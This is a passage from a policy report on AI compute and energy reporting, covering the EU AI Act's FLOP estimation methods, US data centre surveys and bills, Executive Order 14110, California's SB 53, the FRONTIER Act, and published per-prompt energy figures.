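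The AI Office prefers to start with technical dialogues with providers and use its formal powers only where dialogue is not enough, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. It soon used those powers, however. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers, reports that the AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, with additional questions for those whose models pose systemic risk. Mätzler reads the requests as a sign that the AI Office expects the documentation to be ready.

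Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the office's evaluation unit had only 36 people just before the powers took effect. Checking a compute figure against chip counts and model size takes far less labour than testing a model for dangerous abilities, so a small team could do it routinely.

In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act and postponed several deadlines for other kinds of AI, but left the duties for general-purpose models in place. The reference page *Digital Omnibus on AI* describes a new penalty of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day a breach continues. At the maximum rate, the total would exceed a fine of 3% of annual turnover after 219 days. It is unclear whether this penalty applies to missing model documentation. CADE Project's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* describes the AI Office's new role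 as supervising AI systems, such as chatbots, whose provider also developed the underlying model. That role is separate from the documentation of the model itself.

### Two ways to estimate training compute

Developers can estimate training compute from the hardware or from the model's design. The hardware method multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, their utilization and the time. If the number of chips changes during training, the developer calculates each period separately and adds up the results.

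The example run has three stages. Pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text from a very large dataset, uses 0.85 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that scores well, uses 0.25 × 10²⁶. Generating synthetic data, which is training text that an AI model writes, uses the remaining 0.14 × 10²⁶. At the cluster's average speed, these stages take about 62, 18 and 10 days.

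The method based on design counts the operations that training requires. For many large language models, the Commission accepts this approximation:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens the model processes in training, counting a token again each time the model sees it. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter that training requires for each token. Predicting the token takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

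One of the Commission's examples is a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, which gives 7.5 × 10²² FLOP. If the model in the example run has one trillion parameters, pretraining it on 14.2 trillion tokens would take 6 × 10¹² × 1.42 × 10¹³, or about 0.85 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which agrees with the hardware method.

The formula works only for dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. Many recent models use only a fraction of their parameters per token, so inserting the full count would greatly overstate their compute. Reinforcement learning and synthetic data also need a separate calculation, because much of their compute goes to generating text, which takes about two operations per parameter per token instead of six.

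The hardware method can also give a wrong figure, because the guidelines define U only as the average "GPU utilisation". A developer could enter the share of time its chips are busy instead of the share of peak speed they reach. If the developer in the example entered 80% because its chips were busy 80% of the time, the formula would give 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, twice the true figure.

The 30% margin of error applies to both methods, and the developer must document its assumptions. For the example run, an estimate of 1.24 × 10²⁶ allows a true value from 0.87 to 1.61 × 10²⁶. A developer could estimate 7.7 × 10²⁴ in good faith and send no notification, even though it had used 10²⁵, the EU threshold.

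### Which steps count

Under the guidelines, training compute for ordinary general-purpose models includes only the computation that directly contributes to updating the parameters. To decide whether a model poses systemic risk, the guidelines use a cumulative figure that generally includes all computation that contributed to the model's capabilities.

The cumulative figure clearly includes pretraining and fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model. Reinforcement learning also belongs in the total because it updates the parameters and improves the model, although the guidelines do not name it in their list of steps. The computation used to generate synthetic data counts unless the data is publicly accessible, and this includes computation for samples that the developer discards. If the developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it must count the computation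 for all 100.

For the example run, the choice of steps decides whether the model passes a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, the level in several American rules.

| Steps counted | Total (× 10²⁶ FLOP) | Above 10²⁶? |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 0.85 | No |
| Pretraining and synthetic data | 0.99 | No |
| Pretraining and reinforcement learning | 1.10 | Yes |
| All three | 1.24 | Yes |

All four totals are far above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ floating-point operations, so for this model the choice among them would change only the figure in the documentation. For a model trained with about a tenth of the compute, the choice would affect whether it crossed the threshold.

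The guidelines exclude computation that mainly teaches people something, such as exploratory research and failed synthetic data experiments whose results the developer discards. By the same reasoning, an abandoned training run would be excluded unless the final model reuses its parameters. This boundary is awkward because a developer that generates a million samples must count them all if it keeps one, but none if it discards them all and calls the exercise a failed experiment.

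Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) propose a much broader rule in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*. They would count all the computation a developer uses for a project, exempting only open resources that others provide for free and work that only reduces risks to society.

| Activity | Commission guidelines | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Counts | Counts |
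| Private synthetic data, including discarded samples | Counts | Counts |
| Training a larger "teacher" model that the new model learns from | Left out | Counts, unless the teacher is free and open |
| Abandoned versions of the model | Left out if they only taught the developers something | Counts |
| Basic research into training methods | Left out | Unclear, so developers explain their choice |
| Training the model to refuse criminal requests | Counts, because it updates the parameters | Left out if it only reduces risk |
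| Testing for national security risks | Left out | Left out |
| Repeating calculations to save memory | Left out | Counts |

The most important difference concerns the teacher model. In distillation, a developer trains one model to imitate another, usually more capable one, and gets a good model with much less computation. Casper and colleagues cite DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model whose developer reported direct costs of under $6 million. They argue this figure was misleading because it left out the training of DeepSeek-R1, from which V3 had learned.

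The EU rule would also leave out the compute used to train a teacher model. A company could train a very large model for internal use only, distil it into one that took less than 10²⁵ FLOP, and sell the smaller model without notifying anyone. The compute the teacher used to write private training data would still count. The Commission could designate the smaller model because of its capabilities, but it would first have to notice them. This omission is hard to reconcile with the guidelines' principle of counting whatever contributed to capability, since the teacher's abilities pass to the smaller model.

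The case for counting abandoned runs is weaker. Suppose the developer in the example had also abandoned a run after 0.30 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The total would be 1.24 × 10²⁶ under the EU rule and 1.54 × 10²⁶ under the broader one, although the finished model would be the same. Counting abandoned runs therefore makes the total a better measure of the developer's resources than of the model. Casper and colleagues accept this because a narrow rule gives developers an incentive to move work into exempt categories.

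A broad rule could change the totals most by including research. Ebert and colleagues report that final training runs took only 5.7% of OpenAI's compute budget in 2024, while research and development took 64.5%. Attributing all of that research to particular models would increase the models' totals more than tenfold, and developers would need a way to divide shared work among them. Casper and colleagues concede that basic research is a grey area.

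The EU rule counts safety training toward the compute total, which gives developers near a threshold a slight reason to skimp on it. The proposed exemption for safety work would remove that incentive, but developers could then label ordinary training as safety work. In the example, the developer would have to relabel 0.24 × 10²⁶ of its 0.25 × 10²⁶ FLOP of reinforcement learning to get down to 10²⁶, which an auditor should find implausible. A model closer to the threshold would need much less relabelling.

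Casper and colleagues want developers to submit itemized, auditable reports that justify each estimate and exemption. The EU requires only a total and a description of the method. If the developer in the example listed 0.85, 0.25 and 0.14 × 10²⁶ separately, a regulator with a different counting rule could calculate its own total without asking for a new report. Casper and colleagues would also set a separate threshold for cost, because a developer can replace computation with expensive data from human workers, and would have regulators revise the rules as often as every three to six months.

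## What are data centres asked to report in the United States and elsewhere?

The United States has no counterpart to the EU's data centre database, although it is building parts of one. In November 2026, the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the federal agency for energy statistics, proposed a yearly survey of data centres. A law signed on 3 December 2026 will require electric utilities to report how much electricity they sell to data centres.

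### The federal survey

The EIA began with three voluntary pilot studies, announced on 25 March (EIA, 2026). It sent web questionnaires to companies in Texas and Washington state and held interviews in Northern Virginia and Washington, DC. It identified 196 companies that ran data centres in these areas and asked each to describe the energy use of at least one site. The questions covered energy sources, electricity consumption, site characteristics, servers and cooling.

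Senators Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, asked the agency to go further and require yearly reports, according to a 26 March statement from Warren's office (2026). They wanted the reports to include hourly and peak consumption, the price each site pays, the cost of grid upgrades and who bears it, and a comparison of the energy used by AI servers and by ordinary cloud computing. EIA replied that the pilots were the cheapest way to learn which questions would produce good data. It planned a second round in at least three more states and expected to finish both rounds by 30 September, after which it would develop a mandatory survey.

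The proposal, Form EIA-872, appeared on 27 November. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) describes the official notice. The survey would cover every US data centre designed for at least 1 MW of computing equipment, or about 700 accelerators at 1.4 kW each. The EIA expects 1,400 respondents to file once a year, starting in 2027 with 2026 figures. The public can comment until 26 January 2027, and the White House budget office must then approve the form.

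Reporting takes little work. The EIA estimates 12,200 hours and about $1.16 million for all respondents together, or roughly nine hours and $830 each. By comparison, a site that draws a constant 1 MW uses 8,760 MWh a year, which would cost about $700,000 at an assumed price of $80 per MWh.

The notice does not settle whether companies will have to answer, according to Voltgrid News. The EIA's reply to the senators suggests the survey will be compulsory. The agency seems to have the power to require answers, since the senators' letter, published by Senator Elizabeth Warren's office, cites a 1974 law that lets it demand consumption data from major energy users. But the EIA presents the new form as part of its statistics on commercial energy use, and its existing survey of commercial buildings is voluntary for owners. A voluntary survey would probably draw answers mainly from the best-run sites,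 as may have happened in the EU's incomplete first round.

In early 2024 the EIA ordered cryptocurrency miners to report their electricity use, under an emergency approval that skipped the usual public comment. A mining company and a trade group sued, and a federal judge in Texas halted the survey. The EIA then withdrew it and agreed to destroy the answers it had received. Form EIA-872 has a public comment period, which removes that ground for a lawsuit.

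The number of expected respondents looks low. Data centres used 4.4% of US electricity in 2023, according to Department of Energy figures cited in *What BAAJA bill means for data centers* (Edwards, 2026). That is about 176 TWh, or an average draw of 20 GW. Spread over 1,400 sites, it comes to 14 MW each, four times the 3.6 MW from the same calculation for the EU. Very large American sites and the higher threshold explain some of the gap.

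The definition of a site may also affect the count. According to 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, the EIA's definition includes campuses whose buildings share power and cooling. EU operators report each data centre on a campus separately, so if a whole US campus files one form, the US count will be lower than it would be under EU rules. Averages per site would then not be comparable between the US and the EU.

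### What the survey would leave out

The EIA would publish only aggregate figures, under a 2018 law on confidential statistics. That law lets the agency use the answers only for statistics, so it could not pass one site's figures to an environmental regulator or a state utility commission. Operators may answer more candidly as a result, but residents and grid planners would learn nothing about individual sites.

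The notice describes the contents only in general terms, as energy consumption and "energy-related physical and operational characteristics". Questions about cooling might cover water use, but the wording doesn't guarantee it.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, wants Congress to decide what must be reported. Its *Information is Power* (2026) proposes a compulsory EIA framework that would separate the energy used by computing equipment, cooling and power delivery, and also separate training from inference. Operators could supply the first three figures from their own meters. The split between training and inference would often have to come from the developer, but Form EIA-872 as proposed goes to data centres.

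### Figures from utilities

The new law is the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, or BAAJA. EconoTimes' *Trump Enacts Law Making Eligible Data Centers Responsible for Assigned Grid Costs* (2026) reports that the Senate passed it by 62 votes to 33 and the House by 249 to 176. Most of it concerns permits for energy projects and who pays for the grid. Edwards cites a fact sheet from Senator Martin Heinrich, one of the law's sponsors, which says utilities would have to separately report the electricity they sell to data centres. 商傳媒 explains that the EIA must change the existing Form 861 to collect this data.

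Form 861 is the yearly form on which US utilities report their sales, revenue and number of customers. It groups customers into broad classes such as residential, commercial and industrial, so it doesn't distinguish data centres from shops and offices. A separate line for data centres could reveal much more than the survey, because the EIA publishes Form 861 data for each utility by name. Suppose a small utility's only data centre customer houses the example cluster of 20,000 accelerators. At a PUE of 1.2 the site would draw 33.6 MW, and if it ran at full load all year, the utility would report data centre sales of about 294,000 MWh. Anyone who knew the area could match that number to the building. The EIA may decide to withhold such entries, and it has not yet published the revised form.

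Sales figures leave out electricity that a data centre generates with its own gas turbines, and they contain nothing about water, cooling efficiency or computing equipment. They also depend on which customers count as data centres. EconoTimes lists AI data centres, software services and cryptocurrency mines among the facilities that BAAJA's cost rules cover, but Congress is already revising that list.

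On 3 December the Senate passed an amendment, S. 5848, that would exempt sites that mainly provide internet access or communications from paying for grid upgrades. The House may vote on it on 8 December. *Congress Is Fast-Tracking A New BAAJA Data-Center Loophole* (Johnson, 2026) quotes an analysis in which Earthjustice, an environmental law group, warns that the wording could cover cloud companies and services such as ChatGPT and Claude. Earthjustice concedes that the effect is uncertain, and Johnson opposes the amendment. The exemption applies to costs, but if the EIA used the same definition for Form 861, the sales figures could omit much of the AI industry.

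### Registers of large users

PJM, which runs the grid in 13 states, proposed a register of large electricity users in July 2026. Those users could lose power during shortages under the plan (Aton, 2026, *PJM proposes data center registry with teeth*). The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which regulates electricity transmission between states, has since approved a rule requiring utilities to report customers of 50 MW or more to a register of large loads, according to 商傳媒. The body that sets reliability standards for the North American grid has also asked the Commission to approve standards for computing sites of at least that size.

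A threshold of 50 MW suits the grid better than AI oversight. A site reaches 50 MW with about 30,000 accelerators at a PUE of 1.2. The example cluster would fall below the threshold, although it can do 1.24 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days.

### Bills in Congress

Three bills would go further than the survey. Under the Data Center Oversight Act, the EIA would publish who owns each data centre, its energy and water use, and the costs it passes on to other electricity customers. It would also publish any nondisclosure agreements in which local officials promise to keep a project's details secret. Companies that broke the rules could be fined up to $1 million a day.

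That maximum fine would be a much heavier burden for a small data centre than for a large one. A site the size of Colossus 2, running at 70% of its 1,246 MW with a PUE of 1.2, would use about 25,000 MWh a day, which would cost $2 million at $80 per MWh. The fine would increase that cost by half. For a 1 MW site, one day's fine would exceed a year's electricity costs.

The Artificial Intelligence Environmental Impacts Act of 2026 is narrower. It would require sites above 50 MW to report every year to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), the federal pollution regulator. A 2024 bill with a similar name would have set up a voluntary reporting system. The example cluster would again be too small to report under the 2026 bill.

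The third bill, the Clean Cloud Act of 2025, would authorize the EPA and the EIA to collect data on the yearly electricity use of data centres and cryptocurrency mines. The Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* records that senators introduced it and sent it to committee. The bill would cover facilities with at least 100 kW of computing equipment, a fifth of the EU's threshold.

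None of the three bills is law. Any that have not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse and would have to be reintroduced.

Regulators might not need a new law to ask for some of this information. According to the Congressional Research Service, eight members of Congress urged the EPA in 2023 to require disclosure from cryptocurrency mines under its existing Clean Air Act powers. Because those powers are meant to control air pollution, they fit a site with its own gas turbines far better than one that buys all its electricity from the grid.

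### A state example

In Texas, Senate Bill 6, passed in 2025, requires a customer that wants a new grid connection of 75 MW or more to describe its backup generators and tell the utility whether it has made a similar request elsewhere in the state. If a developer plans one 200 MW data centre and applies to three utilities, planners see 600 MW of new demand. Disclosing the other requests lets planners remove the duplicates within Texas, but not those in other states.

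The law requires information about future demand, so it does not produce a record of what each site uses. Texas does keep such a record for cryptocurrency mines above 75 MW, which must register with the state's utility commission and give their location, owner and electricity demand. A mine that fails to register risks a fine of up to $25,000 a day. Many mines have the power connections that AI developers need, but a mine that converts to AI work may drop off the register.

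### The United Kingdom, Japan and China

Outside the EU and the United States, data centres mostly report under general energy laws that governments wrote for factories and large companies.

In the UK, quoted companies and other large companies have had to state their energy use and carbon emissions in their annual reports since 2019. The figures are public, but each covers a whole company, which may own offices and vehicles as well as data centres. Colocation operators can also join an agreement with the government. They accept efficiency targets and report their energy use, and in return they pay less tax on it.

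Japan's energy conservation law requires annual reports to the government from companies that use the equivalent of at least 1,500 kilolitres of crude oil a year, which corresponds to an average electricity draw of a little under 1 MW. Since 2022 the government has set data centre operators a benchmark PUE of 1.4, and it publishes the names of companies that reach their benchmarks. Because the threshold applies to the company as a whole, an operator with several small sites may have to report even if no single site would qualify under the EIA's proposal.

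In China, organisations that use the equivalent of at least 10,000 tonnes of standard coal a year must report their energy use to the authorities annually. Converted at the heat content of electricity, that threshold is about 81,000 MWh, an average draw of roughly 9 MW. Organisations that still fail to report after a warning face a fine of 10,000 to 50,000 yuan, which is trivial for a company of that size. China relies more on limits than on disclosure. A national standard from 2021 sets a maximum PUE of 1.5 and reserves its top grade for sites at 1.2 or below.

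The table compares the rules that are in force or under way, with the EU's for reference.

| Rule | Threshold | Items reported | Recipient | What the public sees | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU data centre reporting | 500 kW of IT power | Energy, water, heat, server capacity | National scheme or EU database | National and EU totals and averages | Set by each country |
| US Form EIA-872 (proposed) | 1 MW of IT design capacity | Energy use, physical and operational characteristics | EIA | National statistics | None announced |
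| US Form 861 (revision required by BAAJA) | Applies to utilities | Electricity sold to data centres | EIA | Figures for each utility, if present practice continues | Fines under the 1974 law |
| Texas Senate Bill 6 | 75 MW connection | Duplicate requests, backup generators | Utility | No site figures | Disclosure is a condition of connection |
| UK company reporting | Quoted and large companies | Energy use, carbon emissions | Shareholders and the companies register | Company totals | Fines for directors |
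| Japan's energy conservation law | 1,500 kilolitres of oil equivalent a year | Energy use, PUE | National government | Names of companies that reach the benchmark | Fines |
| China's energy conservation law | 10,000 tonnes of coal equivalent a year | Energy use | Government energy authorities | No site figures | 10,000 to 50,000 yuan |

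## Who has asked AI developers to report training runs and clusters?

Under American energy rules, officials learn how much electricity a building uses, but not whether anyone is training an AI model inside it. The federal government briefly collected that information. In October 2023, President Joe Biden ordered companies to report large training runs and clusters, and the Commerce Department surveyed some of them in early 2024. President Donald Trump revoked the order a year later, before regular reporting had begun. Newer state laws apply to developers based on how much compute they use for training, but California's law, the model for the others, doesn't require developers to disclose that amount.

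### The 2023 order

Executive Order 14110 relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industry for national defence. The order (Federal Register, 2023) directed the Commerce Department to collect reports from two groups.

One group was companies developing, or intending to develop, "dual-use foundation models", which are large general-purpose models that could pose a serious risk to security or public health, for example by helping non-experts make biological weapons. These companies had to report their current and planned training, their security measures, and who held the model's weights, the parameters a thief would need to copy it. They also had to report the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do dangerous things.

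The other group, anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster, had to report the cluster's existence, location and total computing power.

The order set thresholds for both groups, and the Commerce Department could later change them. A model counted if it was trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, or more than 10²³ if it was trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. A cluster counted if its machines were in a single data centre, had network links faster than 100 gigabits per second, and could in theory reach 10²⁰ FLOP/s.

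The example cluster of 20,000 accelerators has a peak speed of 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, less than half the cluster threshold. At 40% utilization it would do 10²⁶ FLOP in about 72 days, so the developer would have had to report the model even though nobody would have had to report the cluster.

The order also left the cluster threshold open to interpretation, because it did not specify a number format. Reaching 10²⁰ FLOP/s takes about 100,000 H100s with 16-bit numbers, 50,000 with 8-bit numbers, and 25,000 at the doubled 8-bit speed that NVIDIA advertises.

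The order also told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud providers to report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. The reports would at least identify the customer and disclose that the training run existed. Until the department wrote its own definition, a model counted only if it was trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP on a cluster above the 10²⁰ threshold. A foreign customer could have rented the example cluster, trained a model with 1.24 × 10²⁶ FLOP and stayed outside the definition, because the cluster was below the threshold.

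The order did not require reports on energy or water use. It also did not expressly require the total FLOP for each model, although officials could have asked for that figure as part of the information on training.

### The proposal for quarterly reports

On 26 January 2024, the Commerce Department sent a compulsory survey to companies it had identified as developing such models. In September it proposed in the Federal Register (2024) to make the reports regular. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which also runs export controls, would have collected them.

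Every three months, companies would have emailed the bureau about any training run or cluster above the thresholds, including those planned for the six months after the notice was due. Officials would therefore have known about a run before it started if the company had planned it at least three months ahead. The bureau would then have sent questions, and the company would have had 30 days to answer them. A company with nothing new to report would have had to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop.

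The proposal changed the definition of a cluster in three ways. It raised the minimum network speed to 300 gigabits per second, and it specified performance "without sparsity", which ruled out NVIDIA's doubled speeds. It also no longer required all the machines to be in a single data centre, so a developer could not have avoided reporting by splitting a cluster between neighbouring buildings.

Companies were also instructed to count a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations. Counting the pair as one would have halved a developer's total, lowering the example run from 1.24 × 10²⁶ to 0.62 × 10²⁶ operations, below the threshold.

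A larger ambiguity was what counted as a single training run. The proposal applied the threshold to a training run, which it defined as any process by which a model learns from data. In the example, pretraining and reinforcement learning exceed 10²⁶ FLOP only when combined, so the developer would have had to report them if they counted as one run but not if they counted as two.

The introduction to the proposal repeated the duty to report each cluster's location and computing power, but the rule itself listed only training activities, model weights, red-teaming and other safety or security matters as topics for the bureau's questions. The list was a minimum, so the bureau could still have asked about clusters, but a final rule would have been stronger if it had listed clusters too.

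The bureau estimated that zero to 15 companies were above the thresholds, and that the reports would take 5,000 hours a year in total. That is about 330 hours each for 15 companies, compared with nine hours for each data centre operator under the EIA's proposed survey. Most of the work would probably have gone into the questions about security and testing, since developers already have to know how many chips they are using.

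The Defense Production Act would have prohibited officials from publishing the answers unless the president decided that secrecy would harm national defence. The public would not have learned where the clusters were or how many companies had reported.

### What happened after the revocation

Trump revoked the order on his first day in office, 20 January 2025, through Executive Order 14148, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (White House, 2025). His March 2025 letter to Congress confirms this, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) mistakenly attributes the revocation to Executive Order 14179, also from January 2025.

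The revocation did not automatically withdraw the proposed rule. The new order told White House officials to review everything agencies had done under the revoked orders and to rescind, replace or amend it as appropriate. The public comment period had closed in October 2024. As of February 2026, the public record of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) showed no final rule, so the quarterly reporting duty had not taken effect.

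Biden's order relied on the Defense Production Act to demand such reports, so a later president could use the same power again without a new law, as long as Congress keeps the Act in force. But a reporting duty that rests on an executive order is easy to remove, as this one was.

Ansari considers the order a useful precedent because it showed that governments can run a reporting system based on compute and that cloud companies can feasibly report. The evidence only partly supports the first claim, because the Commerce Department collected answers to one survey but never ran the quarterly system. The second claim has less support, because the order only told the department to propose reporting rules for cloud companies.

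### The state laws

California became the first state to partly fill the gap left by the federal government when Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, on 29 September 2025. The act covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. According to the law firm Orrick's guide, *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), this total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification.

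By that count, the example model reaches 1.10 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so the law covers it. The list does not mention synthetic data, which could determine whether the law applies in a closer case. If the developer had used only 0.10 × 10²⁶ FLOP for reinforcement learning, the total would be 0.95 × 10²⁶ without the synthetic data and 1.09 × 10²⁶ with it. The developer would decide for itself whether to count the synthetic data and would not have to send its calculation to anyone.

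Under SB 53, anyone who trains a model above the threshold, or starts to, is a frontier developer. A large frontier developer also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, including its affiliates' revenue, according to an article on the legal site JD Supra. According to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill, *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), the main duties are that developers must publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

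The transparency report for a new model gives its release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions on use. Large developers add summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk. The report does not have to include compute figures, the size or location of clusters, or total energy use. The law does address infrastructure in another way, by setting up a group to design CalCompute, a public cloud platform for researchers.

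New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 also use compute to determine which developers they cover. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of how to implement California's SB 53, describes them as similar frameworks inspired by the California law.

Ziosi and colleagues explain that SB 53 is meant to produce evidence about AI risks for future policy. The law lets companies design their own safety practices and gives government bodies ways to verify the companies' claims. Ziosi and colleagues also say that deciding which companies the law should cover is an important choice for California. That choice would be easier if officials had compute figures for models on both sides of the threshold, and developers must already have estimated these figures to know whether the law applies to them.

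The threshold will also become less informative as more models pass it. In 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security thought that all or virtually all models in use had been trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP. The JD Supra article cites a projection of around 30 models above that level by 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Models below the threshold may matter as well. The law's findings, reproduced in AGORA's database of AI legislation as *California SB 53* (2025), state that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk in future.

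### Federal proposals in 2026

In June 2026 the White House issued an executive order, Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security. It relies on developers voluntarily giving the government access to their models, so it does not restore the compulsory reports of 2024. The day after the order, OpenAI published a proposal for federal policy. It wants Congress to write the California, New York and Illinois rules into federal law and then prevent states from making their own. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, analyses the proposal.

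In July, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which would do much of this. The bill grew out of a discussion draft of nearly 300 pages called the Great American AI Act, according to the policy newsletter Policy Gradients. As of September, it had not moved since going to two House committees on 23 July, according to *FRONTIER Act* (2026) on the legislative tracker LegiScan. Like the bills on data centre reporting, it will lapse if it does not pass before the current Congress ends in January.

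The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the text of the bill, uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations as California, and then sorts developers by money:

| Level | Test | Main additional duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or started to train, a model above 10²⁶ operations | Transparency report for each new model, reports of critical safety incidents |
| Large | Over 36 months, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Safety framework, yearly audit, registration |
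| Very large | Over 36 months, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Continuing assessment by a licensed independent organisation |

In a statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, Representative Scott Franklin, a co-sponsor, defended the spending test because it spares smaller companies. The bill would let the Commerce Department raise the thresholds, which would keep the number of covered companies small as training runs grow. The department could not lower them, which would be a handicap if better methods made dangerous models possible with less than 10²⁶ FLOP.

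None of the reports the bill requires would list compute, clusters or energy. To register, a large developer would give its names, its owners, a contact person, and the addresses of its headquarters and US offices. It would not have to give the address of any data centre. This could matter for the bill's strongest power, which would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend development of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could serve the order at the company's headquarters, but they could not use the register to find out which cluster to check afterwards.

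Officials could still get compute figures indirectly. Auditors and licensed assessors would have access to all records reasonably necessary for their work, which could include compute records. The Commerce Department could also require additional information from very large developers in the reports that follow each assessment. In both cases, someone would have to ask for the figures. Assessors' reports and supporting documents held by the department would be exempt from freedom of information requests.

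The bill would also bar states from imposing new obligations on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, independent audits or incident reports, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). California's SB 53 collects no compute data, and the state probably could no longer amend it to require any. A state law requiring all data centres to report energy use would be more likely to survive, since the bill preserves generally applicable laws.

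An older Senate proposal, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, has a similar design. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal announced it in 2025. It would use a compute threshold to decide which developers must submit models to the Department of Energy for testing before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

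### Thresholds without figures

| Rule | What compute decides | Infrastructure figures required | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | Which models and clusters to report | Location and total computing power of each cluster | Revoked January 2025 |
| Commerce Department proposal | Which runs and clusters to report | Notice of each run and cluster, with details on request | No final rule |
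| California SB 53 | Which developers the law covers | None | In force |
| FRONTIER Act | Which developers the law would cover | None | In House committees |
| EU AI Act | Which models carry systemic risk | Training compute, training time and energy for each model, on request | In force |

Outsiders can infer from a transparency report under SB 53 that a model probably took more than 10²⁶ FLOP, but not whether it took 1.24 × 10²⁶ or ten times as much. Even the first inference is uncertain, because a developer below the threshold can publish a similar report voluntarily. Unlike the EU, California doesn't require a developer to notify officials of its compute estimate when it crosses the threshold, so a developer that miscounts and stays silent may escape notice.

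Developers could easily add the figure, since they must estimate it anyway. The information on clusters would be harder to replace, and the EU's model documentation lacks it too. Biden's order required reporting of the location and capacity of large clusters, and neither SB 53 nor the FRONTIER Act would restore that requirement.

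## Why can published figures on AI's energy use not be compared?

Most reporting laws keep figures on individual models and sites confidential, so the public depends on what companies choose to release. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI, Mistral (a French AI developer) and Google each published figures for answering a single request, and researchers at Microsoft published an estimate in September. Three of the four published energy figures, which range from 0.24 to 0.34 watt-hours (Wh) but measure different things, and OpenAI gave no method.

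| Source | Figure | What one unit is | What it includes | Period | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 0.24 Wh, 0.03 g CO₂e, 0.26 ml of water | Median text prompt in the Gemini apps | Servers, idle machines, cooling and power losses, but no training | May 2025 | Published in detail |
| OpenAI | 0.34 Wh, 0.3 ml of water | "Average" ChatGPT query | Not stated | Published June 2025 | None |
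| Mistral | 1.14 g CO₂e, 45 ml of water | 400-token answer from its assistant, Le Chat | Marginal impact, from a life-cycle assessment | Published July 2025 | Peer-reviewed study with the French environment agency |
| Microsoft researchers | 0.31 Wh | Median query to a model with over 200 billion parameters | Servers and overhead in large-scale use | Published September 2025 | Published, but a calculation rather than a measurement |

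*Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) provides the Google figures and describes the OpenAI and Mistral figures. *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling* (Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues, 2025) provides the Microsoft estimate.

All four figures are old by the industry's standards. Google's energy use per median prompt fell 33-fold in the year to May 2025, so a figure from that month is a poor guide to the models people use now. Yet in November 2026, *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand* (Garland and Heneghan, 2026) still compared its own model with the figures from Google, OpenAI and Microsoft.

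Mistral's emissions figure of 1.14 g can't be reliably converted into energy use. It would correspond to 28 Wh on the French grid, which emits 41 g per kilowatt-hour (kWh), but to 3 Wh on the US grid, which emits 384 g per kWh. Both estimates are probably too high, because a life-cycle assessment normally also includes emissions from making the equipment.

### One prompt, many figures

Google's method is the most detailed of the four, so its energy figure per prompt is the easiest to break down. Elsworth and colleagues measured electricity at the power supplies of the machines that run Gemini, added it up for each model over at least a day, and divided by the number of prompts. The first five rows below are their results. Each of the other rows applies one ratio from another source to the same prompt to show the size of that effect. These rows are not estimates of Gemini's actual energy use.

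| What the figure counts | Calculation | Wh per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators only, in Google's most efficient tenth of data centres | Measured | 0.10 |
| Accelerators only, in all its data centres | Measured | 0.14 |
| Plus ordinary processors and memory | 0.14 + 0.06 | 0.20 |
| Plus idle machines | 0.20 + 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Plus cooling and power losses (the published figure) | 0.22 + 0.02 | 0.24 |
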